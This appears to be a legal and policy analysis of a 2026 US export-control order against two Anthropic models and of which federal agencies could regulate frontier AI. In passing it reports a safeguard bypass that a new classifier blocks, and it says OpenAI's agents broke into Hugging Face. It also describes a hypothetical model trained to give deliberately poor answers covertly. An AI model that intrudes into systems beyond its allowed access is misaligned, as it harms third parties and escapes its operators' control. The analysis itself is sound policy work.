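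It is hard to choose between these accounts because Anthropic ran its own tests and the government has not published its evaluation. Several outside experts supported the company. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist to whom Anthropic showed the research, concluded that the controls "harm US cybersecurity", according to CEPA, a policy institute. Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the controls. But officials may have known things that these experts did not. Hoefer's *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026) mentions a single-source report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says officials never raised this. If the report was true, the order was considerably more reasonable than the public evidence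 suggests.

The two sides may also have been applying different standards. Hoefer distinguishes between judging a model by whether it adds much to what an attacker can already get elsewhere and judging it only by whether it has a dangerous ability. Anthropic's defense works only under the first standard. Hoefer expects officials to gradually adopt the second because it is easier to apply, since they would not need to know what every other model can do.

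The dispute ended in negotiation. Sacks wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem so that Fable could return to general release, as InfoQ (2026) reported. On June 26 Lutnick let a list of trusted partners and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models. In a post on X quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited a new evaluation of the "diversion risks". Fable returned the next day.

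By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for testing. It also said researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, had found both the old and the new safeguards extremely strong. If CAISI agrees, that is awkward for the government, although safeguards that are strong overall can still have a serious flaw.

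### The legal basis for the letter

The Export Control Reform Act became law in August 2018. Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018) describes it as the permanent statutory authority for the Export Administration Regulations, the rules on what American companies may send abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the regulations, which cover physical goods, software and "technology", roughly the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item.

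An export can happen without anything leaving the country. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. For example, if a Canadian engineer on a work visa opens a controlled design file in San Francisco, the regulations treat the engineer's employer as having exported the file to Canada. The rule does not apply to releases to lawful permanent residents.

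Normally a company checks a published list to see whether it needs an export license. BIS can also send an is-informed letter, which requires one company to get a license for a stated export, with immediate effect and no public comment. BIS has sent such letters to Nvidia about chip sales to China, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, 2024) listed the export regulations among the more promising existing powers. But the June letter was the first known use of those regulations against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

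Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the U.S. Code, part of the 2018 Act, which requires the commerce secretary to control emerging technologies essential to national security. It also allows interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required", which seems to fit an is-informed letter.

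However, section 4817(b)(1) applies only to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". In the text on FindLaw, subsection (a) requires a regular process led by the president, with Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other agencies taking part. The process must consider how far foreign countries have developed the technology and include public notice and comment. On June 18, Representatives Sam Liccardo, Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Ted Lieu, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether the department had followed the required process before it acted and, if not, why it could skip that process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

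The government could cite BIS's 2018 request for public comments on AI as a possible emerging technology. But that request described the field in very general terms, and asking for comments on a broad category falls short of identifying a technology within it. Section 4817 also requires the secretary to consider the destination countries and likely users when deciding how strict a control should be, which is hard to reconcile with a requirement that applies equally to a Canadian lawyer and a Russian intelligence officer.

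The other ground is section 744.22(b) of the regulations, which does not require prior identification. It lets BIS require a license when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach a "military-intelligence end use" or a military intelligence agency in certain countries. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* lists China, Russia, Belarus, Venezuela, Iran and North Korea among those countries.

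The definition of a military-intelligence end use is narrow. It covers activities such as developing, operating or repairing equipment on certain military control lists, in support of a body such as the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The GRU's use of Mythos to break into an American power company would not clearly count unless the hacking tools were on one of those lists. The separate wording about diversion to such an agency is broader and probably more useful to the government.

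Mayer Brown accepts that the models' hacking abilities provide some factual basis for a finding of risk. But the firm knows of no precedent for using this ground to cover every foreign person, whatever the country or use. The department's best reply is probably that Anthropic could not have singled out users working for the GRU if it could not tell which users were foreign, and that an agent could easily have opened an account from a friendly country.

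Applying for a formal license would have done little to help Anthropic, because BIS reviews applications under section 744.22 with a presumption of denial. The company's realistic choices were to negotiate or sue.

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026). State, Defense and Energy review license applications, but BIS does not necessarily consult them before sending an is-informed letter.

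Kessler's answer is plausible for section 744.22(b), which mentions only BIS, but it does not hold for section 4817, which requires an interagency process before any control. If nobody had run that process, the department had one legal ground for the letter instead of two.

Kessler also denied that the letter was based on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. He said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that CAISI does that work. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* criticizes this division of labor because CAISI evaluates models but cannot restrict them, and BIS, which can, is not primarily an evaluator.

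### Controlling the weights

Export law applies most clearly to a frontier model's weights. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, calls them the technology itself, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* agrees that giving someone the weights is probably a release of technology. If Anthropic sent Fable's weights to a data center in Singapore, that would be an ordinary export, and giving the Canadian engineer a copy in San Francisco would be a deemed export.

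People who use Fable through a website never receive the weights, which stay on the company's servers, so a control on weights alone would not have affected Anthropic's customers. Such a control would mainly have affected the company's foreign staff, including, as Rozenshtein notes, some of the researchers it needed to fix the problem. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that a ban on foreign nationals shuts most of the labs' engineers out of their own best models, because up to 70 percent of technical staff are foreign-born. That overstates the effect, since many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents, whom the order did not cover.

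The United States briefly had a published rule on weights, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule. Issued in January 2025, it required a license to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, the rule exempted weights a developer had already published and closed models less powerful than the best published one. BIS thought at the time that no existing model met the threshold.

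The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce this rule. Several accounts say it rescinded the rule that year, but the rule stayed on the books for another 18 months. The department still had a written rule on weights when it sent the June letter, but it relied on other provisions. It formally removed the control on weights through a new regulation on November 19, 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). That was five months after it had decided that a frontier model was dangerous enough to need a worldwide license requirement. Companies now have no published threshold for when their weights need a license.

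Published weights are exempt because the regulations do not cover technology or software that its owner has made freely available to the public, for example by posting it online. A developer would normally need no license to post weights for anyone to download, so export controls are weakest against open-weight releases.

The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that this exception might also have helped Anthropic. It seems unlikely to cover the weights, which Anthropic never published. But if the department counts letting someone query Fable as releasing the model, it could not easily deny that Anthropic had already released it to the general public by June 12. The department could answer that customers had accepted terms of use that limited what they did with it. Anthropic could not have claimed a public release for Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use.

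### Controlling particular answers

Even if a chatbot's users never receive its weights, they receive its answers, and an answer could itself be "technology" if it contains the information someone needs to build a controlled item. An article in Just Security argues that it makes no difference whether a person or an AI system wrote the answer, since a detailed schematic for a missile guidance system is as dangerous in a chat window as in a leaked document. Rozenshtein thinks this theory arguably covers outputs that could help an adversary carry out a cyberattack.

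The theory gives the government a real legal basis to act, but mostly for narrow controls. The regulations already cover some technology for developing intrusion software, but they exempt information that people share to report vulnerabilities or respond to incidents. Providing working attack code to a foreign intelligence service might need a license, while describing a flaw to a software owner who needs to fix it probably would not. A developer could comply by blocking answers that provide attack code and still allowing those that help owners fix flaws.

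To justify shutting off all foreign access, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably separate dangerous answers from routine defensive work. The two sides disagreed on that factual question. Officials described a bypass that would let foreign users get the dangerous answers despite the filters, while Anthropic's account was that the filters had let through routine defensive work.

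The letter did not help the government make this argument. Rozenshtein assumed that officials wanted to control certain dangerous outputs, but he published his analysis on June 15, the day before Bloomberg published the letter's text. The later Harvard Law Review essay points out that the letter required a license for the two models and did not mention particular outputs. The department did not specify which controlled items the models' answers could help someone build. The essay also argues that an answer Fable has not yet written is at most "potential access" to technology, which BIS has said is not a release.

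### Controlling access to a hosted model

The worldwide shutdown depended on the much broader theory that letting a foreigner use the model is an export even if the answers are harmless. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of software in the cloud is not an export as long as the provider transfers no technology or source code. Companies have relied on these opinions for years, and BIS still had them on its website in June. Under them, using Fable to summarize a contract for a law firm in Toronto is a service rather than an export.

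The Harvard Law Review essay finds more evidence against the department in its own regulations. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that foreigners who briefly see an item do not necessarily receive technology, because they have to learn something about the technology itself. The essay also compares a hosted model with object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. Giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export, although a skilled person could work backward from it to learn about the source code, and a Fable user sees far less than someone who has object code.

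The government's best counterargument is that a rival could distill a model by asking it a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If enough answers let a rival reproduce much of what a model can do, access provides more than a glimpse of the technology. But this argument would justify limits on mass querying or suspicious accounts much better than a ban that stops a Canadian lawyer from asking about a contract.

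Loveless sets out the general case for the government in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. Export controls have long covered intangible software and technology, and a frontier model has exactly the mix of civilian and military uses that the controls exist to govern. This is a strong reason to think a model can be a controlled item, but it does not show that every use of the model over the internet is an export.

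Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review essay therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Rozenshtein calls the department's authority "plausible", mainly because of the weights and dangerous outputs, but says it is far from clear that remote use, which is how most people use frontier models, is an export. The essay concentrates on remote use and also finds the legal support uncertain. It has the advantage of addressing the actual letter.

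A broad reading would also create duties for Anthropic's customers. Greenberg Traurig warned companies whose software sends requests to Fable that they might have to stop their foreign employees from using it, even inside the United States. For example, a bank in Chicago could break export law if an analyst from India used an internal tool that runs on Fable.

Even on the broadest reading, the controls apply only to foreign persons. The June order took Fable away from Americans only because Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign. The company has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect data on citizenship and nationality, according to HSF Kramer. If it can check nationality next time, it could obey an identical order and keep selling the model to Americans. An American who wanted to misuse the model would still have access, and so would a foreign agent with convincing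 false documents.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered giving BIS clearer power over remote use. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee and will expire on January 3, 2027, unless the Senate passes it first.

The *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill in Congress, would let the Commerce Department regulate a foreign person's use of a controlled item remotely over a network. The secretary would first have to determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The bill's supporters were mainly concerned about Chinese companies renting advanced chips, but the definition covers any item under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. If a model's weights are such an item, the department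 could require a license for foreigners to use the model.

Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both treat the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power now. A court might give that inference limited weight, because Congress sometimes passes laws to confirm a power that an agency already has. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS itself supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the change, which is stronger evidence that BIS lacks the power.

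In November, BIS acted on chips without waiting for the Senate. Its new rule requires a license for advanced chips that a company knows are going to a data center anywhere in the world, if the center provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. According to WilmerHale, the rule appears to claim more authority than BIS has used before, since BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations. But the rule still depends on someone exporting physical chips, so it gives BIS only modest support for controlling a model that runs on a server in Virginia.

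The bill would not close the gap for American users either, because it too covers only foreign persons. The department would have to keep two congressional committees informed about planned regulations on remote access, but the bill does not mention is-informed letters, so another secretary could perhaps repeat the June order without telling Congress first.

### Why no court has ruled

The 2018 Act makes export decisions unusually hard to challenge. It exempts them from the parts of the Administrative Procedure Act that require public comment on rules and let judges overturn arbitrary decisions. To overturn the letter, Anthropic would have had to show that it violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded the department's statutory powers, not just that the department's evidence was poor. The Supreme Court stressed in *NRC v. Texas* (2025) that the second kind of claim rarely succeeds.

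The exemption also weakens one precedent that would otherwise help a developer. *Loper Bright* ended judges' deference to agencies on ambiguous statutes, but it did so by interpreting the Administrative Procedure Act, so the government could argue that the ruling does not apply to export decisions. *West Virginia v. EPA* does not depend on that act, so a developer could still cite it to argue that Congress never clearly gave BIS power over who may use an AI service.

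The only company known to have sued over the letter was an Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech. The company, which has staff in Canada, filed its complaint in federal court in Washington on June 23 and asked a judge to vacate the order, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, on which it had built its platform. Legion argued that the order exceeded both the 2018 Act and emergency-powers law, which protects the free flow of "informational materials".

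According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the export regulations lack this protection. However, section 4817 forbids the secretary to use the section's emerging-technology power on anything the protection covers. Legion could have cited this limit against the first of the department's two grounds, although the protection excludes some controlled technology and no court has decided whether it covers a chatbot's answers.

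Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, as Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion, confirms in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The government would probably have asked the judge to dismiss it anyway, since there was no longer an order to overturn. While a company's appeal was pending in an arms export case, the State Department stopped automatically refusing the company's license applications, so the D.C. Circuit (2007) dismissed the appeal as moot and vacated the lower court's judgment.

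Courts can still hear a challenge to a government action that has ended if it was too short to litigate and is likely to happen again to the same party. An 18-day order against a company that releases several models a year might well qualify. Anthropic would have been the obvious plaintiff, but it chose to negotiate. HSF Kramer suggests that other companies in this position also consider negotiating, because it may be faster than litigation. This is sensible advice for each company, but if they all follow it, BIS can keep using this power without a court reviewing it.

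Kessler seemed comfortable with that. Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked him how the government could make the next developer cooperate. Kessler replied that developers now knew the bureau could restrict the spread of their models if they stayed outside the June order's voluntary process, S&P Global reported. Gregory Meeks, the committee's top Democrat, objected that the administration increasingly makes policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply to everyone.

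### What a ruling or a statute would settle

A July 31 Congressional Research Service report lists waiting for the courts as one of Congress's options in the government's disputes with Anthropic, according to MeriTalk. Waiting will not resolve the export question, because Legion's suit is over and Anthropic's lawsuits concern the Pentagon. For a court to rule on it, BIS would probably have to send another letter to a company willing to challenge it in court.

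If a court then held that using a hosted model is not an export, BIS could still control weights and perhaps dangerous answers, and it could still press a company to improve its filters. But it could no longer cut off every foreign user merely because the model has a dangerous ability. If the court ruled for the government, BIS could send a similar letter to any company that offers a hosted model to foreigners, and perhaps to other cloud software companies.

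A judge might avoid that question and rule only that the department had cited the wrong provisions. BIS could then send a better-drafted letter. It could also use a temporary category on its control list, as Mayer Brown suggests, to publish technical limits that apply to every developer. That would address Meeks's complaint about private letters, but not the doubts about whether remote use is an export.

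The Remote Access Security Act would largely remove those doubts for foreign users, but Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would limit BIS's authority. If Congress passed both bills as written, BIS could control foreign access in order to keep a model from Russian intelligence, but not if an imminent catastrophic risk was a substantial part of its reasons. Officials would often have both reasons for controlling a model that is good at hacking.

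## Which other federal bodies could claim authority over a model?

Export controls cover only what foreigners receive, so keeping a dangerous model from Americans would require a different law. Several agencies enforce statutes that might apply, and the president has emergency powers. Some of these laws could apply while a company is still training a model, but others cover only what people do with it. None clearly lets the government stop the release of a general-purpose model, although a 1954 law on nuclear secrets comes close for one kind of danger. Without a comprehensive statute, Froman expects the government to have to rely on "ad hoc legal contortions".

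### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has the broadest statute. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" whatever the product, so the commission could bring a case against a frontier developer without a new law.

To prove deception, the FTC has to show that a company said, did or left out something likely to mislead a reasonable consumer in a way that mattered, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026). This test could clearly apply to a developer's safety promises. If a company promised to test every model for help with biological weapons and then skipped the tests, the FTC could argue that it had deceived its customers, but would have to show that they cared about the promise. The company could also avoid future violations by withdrawing the promise, so a deception case could force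 it to be honest about a model without making the model safer.

The ban on unfair practices goes further, covering any practice that causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. Because likely injury is enough, the FTC can act before anyone is harmed. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court held that a hotel company's weak data security could be unfair even though outside hackers had stolen the data. The FTC could argue by analogy that it is unfair to release a model with weak safeguards against its use in hacking. That would extend the ruling considerably, because Wyndham had failed to protect its own guests, while the victims of an AI-assisted attack might never have dealt with the developer.

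The FTC has occasionally acted against models because of how they were trained. In 2021 the photo-app company Everalbum agreed to delete face-recognition models it had trained on customers' pictures without proper consent. The FTC objected to how the company got its data, not to what the models could do.

The FTC can also demand information from companies it does not suspect of wrongdoing. In September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information on how their chatbots affect children. It could use the same power to demand safety test results from every frontier developer before a release. The government now gets those results only when developers agree to share them.

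For now the FTC is moving away from cases about dangerous abilities. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration told the FTC to review past investigations and orders for theories that "unduly burden AI innovation". The FTC later set aside its order against Rytr, a company whose writing tool could produce fake reviews. DiResta's *The Federal Trade Commission's Current Approach to AI Regulation* treats that decision as a key example of the change. Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation* reports that the FTC still pursues false claims about AI products but has cut back cases about what the products can do. A case against a developer because its model writes attack code would be of the second kind.

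The commission's main new idea concerns political bias. In July the FTC (2026) proposed a policy statement under which a company could violate Section 5 by secretly steering a model toward goals its users did not ask for and would not expect. Ordinary errors would not be violations, and a company could protect itself with a prominent disclosure, though probably not one buried in its terms of service.

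This theory covers how a developer trains its models, so it could affect safety work too. Suppose a developer trains a model to give a deliberately poor answer to anyone who asks for help growing a pathogen, without telling them. The FTC might call that an undisclosed distortion, whereas an open refusal hides nothing from the user. PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI’s Honesty Problem* points out that the commission has no test for telling a deliberate distortion from an honest mistake. The commission had not finalized the statement or said when it might.

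The statement's claim to override state law looks weaker. The International Center for Law & Economics told the commission that the established forms of implied preemption fit poorly with the FTC Act. The conflict would be clear only if a state law required a company to deceive its customers, and state rules on risk management or transparency usually don't require that.

### CAISI

Unlike the FTC, CAISI has expertise in frontier models but no legal power over the companies that build them. The Commerce Department set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which mostly writes voluntary standards and guidance.

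Developers voluntarily give the office access to unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024, covering major new models before and after release. CAISI can therefore find a danger before the public has the model, but the developer decides what to do about it. CAISI doesn't need permission to test a model with published weights, and in 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

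CAISI's small budget of about $15 million is not secure. Like most of the government, the office presumably runs on the stopgap funding law that Trump signed on September 2. That money runs out on December 11, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). If Congress passes no new funding by then, CAISI might have to suspend most of its testing. Companies could keep releasing models, because no law makes them wait for a test.

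### The NSA, CISA and the Justice Department

The National Security Agency collects foreign intelligence and protects the government's classified systems. Its director decides which models the June 2 executive order covers, but no statute gives him authority over private developers, so the decision has no legal effect on a company that stays out of the program. The agency's main advantage is its access to information, since it might learn before the developer does that a foreign group has stolen a model's weights.

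The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, can give binding orders, but only to civilian federal agencies. The department used this power in 2017 to make them remove software from the Russian company Kaspersky. CISA could likewise order agencies to stop using a risky model before anything went wrong, but everyone else could keep using it. The June order required CISA to issue new directives and guidance on a 30-day timetable, according to the National Law Review (2026).

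A 2022 law requires companies that run critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours, and CISA writes the rules for those reports. If the rules counted a frontier developer as one of these companies, it would probably have to report the theft of its weights. Officials would learn of the theft only afterwards, but this would still improve on the state laws, which generally require a report only once the theft has caused harm.

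Another cyber law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, expires on December 11 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). It protects companies from lawsuits, including antitrust suits, when they share information about threats and software flaws. The June order asked the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators would work together to find and fix flaws. Without the 2015 law, their lawyers might well advise them to share less.

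The same order directed the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. That power applies to how AI is used, and normally after a crime. Prosecutors would find it harder to charge a developer whose own agents broke into another company, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, because the main computer-crime statute punishes intentional access and the developer can say it never intended its agents to break in.

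### The Energy Department

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 is the strongest existing law for stopping a model's release, but it applies only in a very narrow field. It makes information about the design of nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone creates it, even if the government never had it. Under this reading of the Act, a model that worked out a usable bomb design from published physics would have produced secret data. Anyone who passes on such data with reason to believe it will harm the United States or help a foreign country commits a crime, and the government can ask a judge for an injunction to prevent the disclosure.

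A developer that had seen its model produce these designs in testing could hardly deny having "reason to believe." The judge could keep the model off the market, but might order better filters instead.

The government has tried this once against a publisher, in March 1979, when a federal judge in Wisconsin barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case that September, after a newspaper had printed similar material, so no appeals court decided whether the law is constitutional when applied to someone who used only public sources.

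The Department of Energy has so far worked with AI companies by agreement. Its nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since 2024. The bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would make such testing compulsory and extend it to other dangers. The department's existing authority over nuclear secrets would not help with a model that was good at hacking or designing viruses.

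### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct private industry for national defense. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains its three remaining parts. Title I lets the president make companies accept government contracts and fill them first. Title III provides loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production. Title VII contains assorted other powers. Presidents of both parties use the act often. On October 22 Trump invoked it to support oil production, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*.

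President Biden applied the Defense Production Act to frontier models in his executive order of October 30, 2023, which relied on the section that lets the president require reports from companies. Companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how they protected the weights, and the results of their safety tests. The department began collecting this information in early 2024. That September it proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, including from companies that planned such training within the next six months. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, before the department had finished the rule.

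This is the closest the federal government has come to supervising training, and a president could start it again by executive order while the statute remains in force. The reports would reach officials before any harm, but the 2023 order gave nobody the power to stop a release, even if the test results were alarming. Critics also objected that Congress wrote the act to keep the military supplied, not to monitor software safety, and no court ruled on that objection.

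The president would struggle to use the act to prevent a model's release. To control how a material reaches civilians, the president must find that it is "a scarce and critical material essential to the national defense" and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without badly disrupting the market. A model is not scarce, because a company can run another copy wherever it has spare computing power. Advanced chips are scarce, and an order giving the military first claim on them could slow a company's next training run, though only as a side effect. The original act also let the president requisition private property, which might have included a model's weights, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, as Taxpayers for Common Sense recounts.

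Most of the Defense Production Act is due to expire on December 11, 2026. Congress moved the date from September 30 in section 2004 of the September stopgap law. A lapse is quite possible, since the act lapsed in October and November of last year. During a lapse, agencies cannot put priority ratings on new contracts, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four sections that never expire. The information-gathering section is not one of them, so a president could not use the act to bring back the 2023 reports during a lapse.

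One of the four permanent sections could help AI companies more than their critics. It lets officials invite competitors to make a voluntary agreement that serves national defense, and gives participants a defense against antitrust suits. Manufacturers of medical supplies made such an agreement during the pandemic. Frontier developers that feared a lawsuit over an agreement to slow down could ask for the same protection. The attorney general would first have to consult the FTC's chair and find that no agreement less harmful to competition would serve the purpose. The current chair, Andrew Ferguson, might object. In September he questioned the sincerity of AI companies that ask for regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions so they can agree on limits, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

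A House bill, H.R. 7688, would renew the act until September 30, 2031, and restrict Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April. Representative Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, then offered its text as an addition to the annual defense bill, in *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026).

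### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets the president block or prohibit transactions involving property in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. The president must first declare an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad. Most US economic sanctions rest on this law.

In one respect, sanctions fit a hosted model better than export controls do. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover certain cloud-based services, while the Commerce Department has long treated cloud computing as outside its export rules. After an emergency declaration, the Treasury could forbid American companies to provide a model to a named country or group, even before any attack occurred.

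However, IEEPA doesn't let the president restrict "informational materials," which may include a chatbot's answers. In 2020 two federal judges blocked parts of Trump's attempt to ban TikTok under IEEPA, partly for this reason. The government got a firm legal basis for a ban only when Congress passed a separate law in 2024. A judge might find the TikTok cases less relevant to an order that covered only help with hacking, but a developer would cite them first.

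IEEPA also applies only where there is a foreign interest, so it gives the president no obvious way to keep a model from Americans. Several frontier developers have foreign shareholders, and a government lawyer might argue that this gives foreigners an interest in everything the company sells. Courts would probably resist that argument, because a shareholder does not normally own the company's property.

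IEEPA may be most useful against foreign models. Under a 2019 executive order based on it, the Commerce Department can bar technology supplied by companies under a foreign adversary's control, and in 2024 it banned new sales of Kaspersky's software in the United States. According to the Harvard essay, this order is a poor basis for the action against Anthropic because it concerns imports. The government could, however, use it to stop a Chinese company from selling access to its model in the United States, though stopping the spread of published weights would be much harder.

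### The FCC and the sector regulators

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has authority over interstate communication by wire and radio. Trump's December 2025 order asked it to consider adopting a national disclosure standard. It does not appear to have done so, and recent court decisions suggest that it would lose a court challenge if it did.

In January 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the FCC's net-neutrality rules because it found that internet access is an "information service", a category that Congress left largely unregulated. A model running on a company's servers is even less like telephone service than internet access is. Another appeals court held in *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019) that the commission generally can't stop states from regulating a service that it has no power to regulate itself. The FCC has much clearer authority over telephone calls, and in 2024 it ruled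 that existing limits on robocalls cover AI-generated voices.

Some sector regulators can demand proof that a product is safe before it is sold, but no one can demand such proof before a frontier model is released. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before companies sell them, including software intended to diagnose or treat disease, and it has authorized more than a thousand devices that use AI. If a startup builds a cancer-detection tool on a frontier model, the FDA can keep the tool off the market until it has evidence that the tool works, and the startup may have to answer questions about the underlying model. But the FDA cannot require anything of the model's developer unless that developer also promotes the model for medical use, and people could still use the same model to write software and attack code without any FDA review.

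Other regulators face the same limit. The Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers in 2024 for exaggerating their use of AI. It could also act against a developer that lied to investors about its safety record, but not against one that told them the truth about a dangerous model.

### How far courts would let them go

*Loper Bright* ended judges' deference to agencies' readings of the law, which most weakens an agency claiming authority over a new subject, as the FCC would be. The ruling matters less where Congress explicitly gave an official discretion. The Defense Production Act, for example, lets the president use Title I when he "deems" it "necessary or appropriate" for national defense. A judge would still decide the limits of that discretion but would leave most choices within them to the president.

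The major questions doctrine, the rule in *West Virginia v. EPA*, is a bigger obstacle to anything resembling a license. Judges are even more suspicious when Congress has considered granting a power and has not done so, as with licensing frontier models. A two-week order against one model is a smaller claim of authority and might escape the doctrine.

An emergency would not necessarily help a federal body claim authority over a model. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six Supreme Court justices held that IEEPA does not let the president impose tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote, "There is no exception to the major questions doctrine for emergency statutes" (quoted in Reason, 2026). He also suggested that courts should be skeptical when officials rely on an alleged emergency to take over powers reserved for Congress, according to SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court strikes down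 tariffs* (2026).

Only three justices relied on the major questions doctrine, as Harvard Undergraduate Law Review's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* explains, so lower courts do not have to follow that part of the decision. They must follow the narrower holding that IEEPA's list of powers does not include tariffs. The list does include blocking and prohibiting foreign transactions, so the decision does little to weaken an order that cuts off foreign users, though it would count heavily against an attempt to build a general approval system on IEEPA.

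The president also has much more control over the commissions than he did a year ago. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that he can dismiss FTC commissioners without giving a reason, overturning a 1935 precedent. The Congressional Research Service, in *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), expects the ruling to reach most commissions that write rules or bring cases, although the Court kept the Federal Reserve's protection in a separate decision. A president can now remove commissioners who pursue AI companies if he wants light regulation, or replace those who refuse to pursue a company he has a grudge against.

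This makes Rasser's proposal for a review agency with fixed, staggered terms look considerably weaker, because an agency that gives orders to companies would almost certainly fall under the ruling. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could still require a quorum or a supermajority vote. If an order against a model needed support from members of both parties, a president could not easily use the agency to punish a company. But the president could then stop the agency from acting by leaving the other party's seats empty. Only two commissioners voted on the FTC's July statement, although Congress designed the commission for five.

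Developers could raise free-speech claims against whichever body acts. Arnold & Porter expects them to argue that choices about what a model says are editorial judgments, and that terms such as "objectivity" are too vague to enforce. The FTC can reply that the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial claims. An agency that tried to stop a company from publishing weights would have a harder case, because courts have treated some computer code as speech and are very reluctant to block publication in advance. Courts have barely begun to consider how the First Amendment applies to AI. In 2025, at an early stage of a suit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech, and the parties later settled.

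| Body | Main power | What it reaches | Can it act before harm? | Record on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC | Ban on unfair or deceptive practices; information demands | Claims about a model; sometimes training or release | Yes, if injury is likely | Cases over false claims and misused data; 2025 chatbot study |
| CAISI | Testing by agreement | Models before and after release | It can test but not stop a release | Agreements with developers since 2024 |
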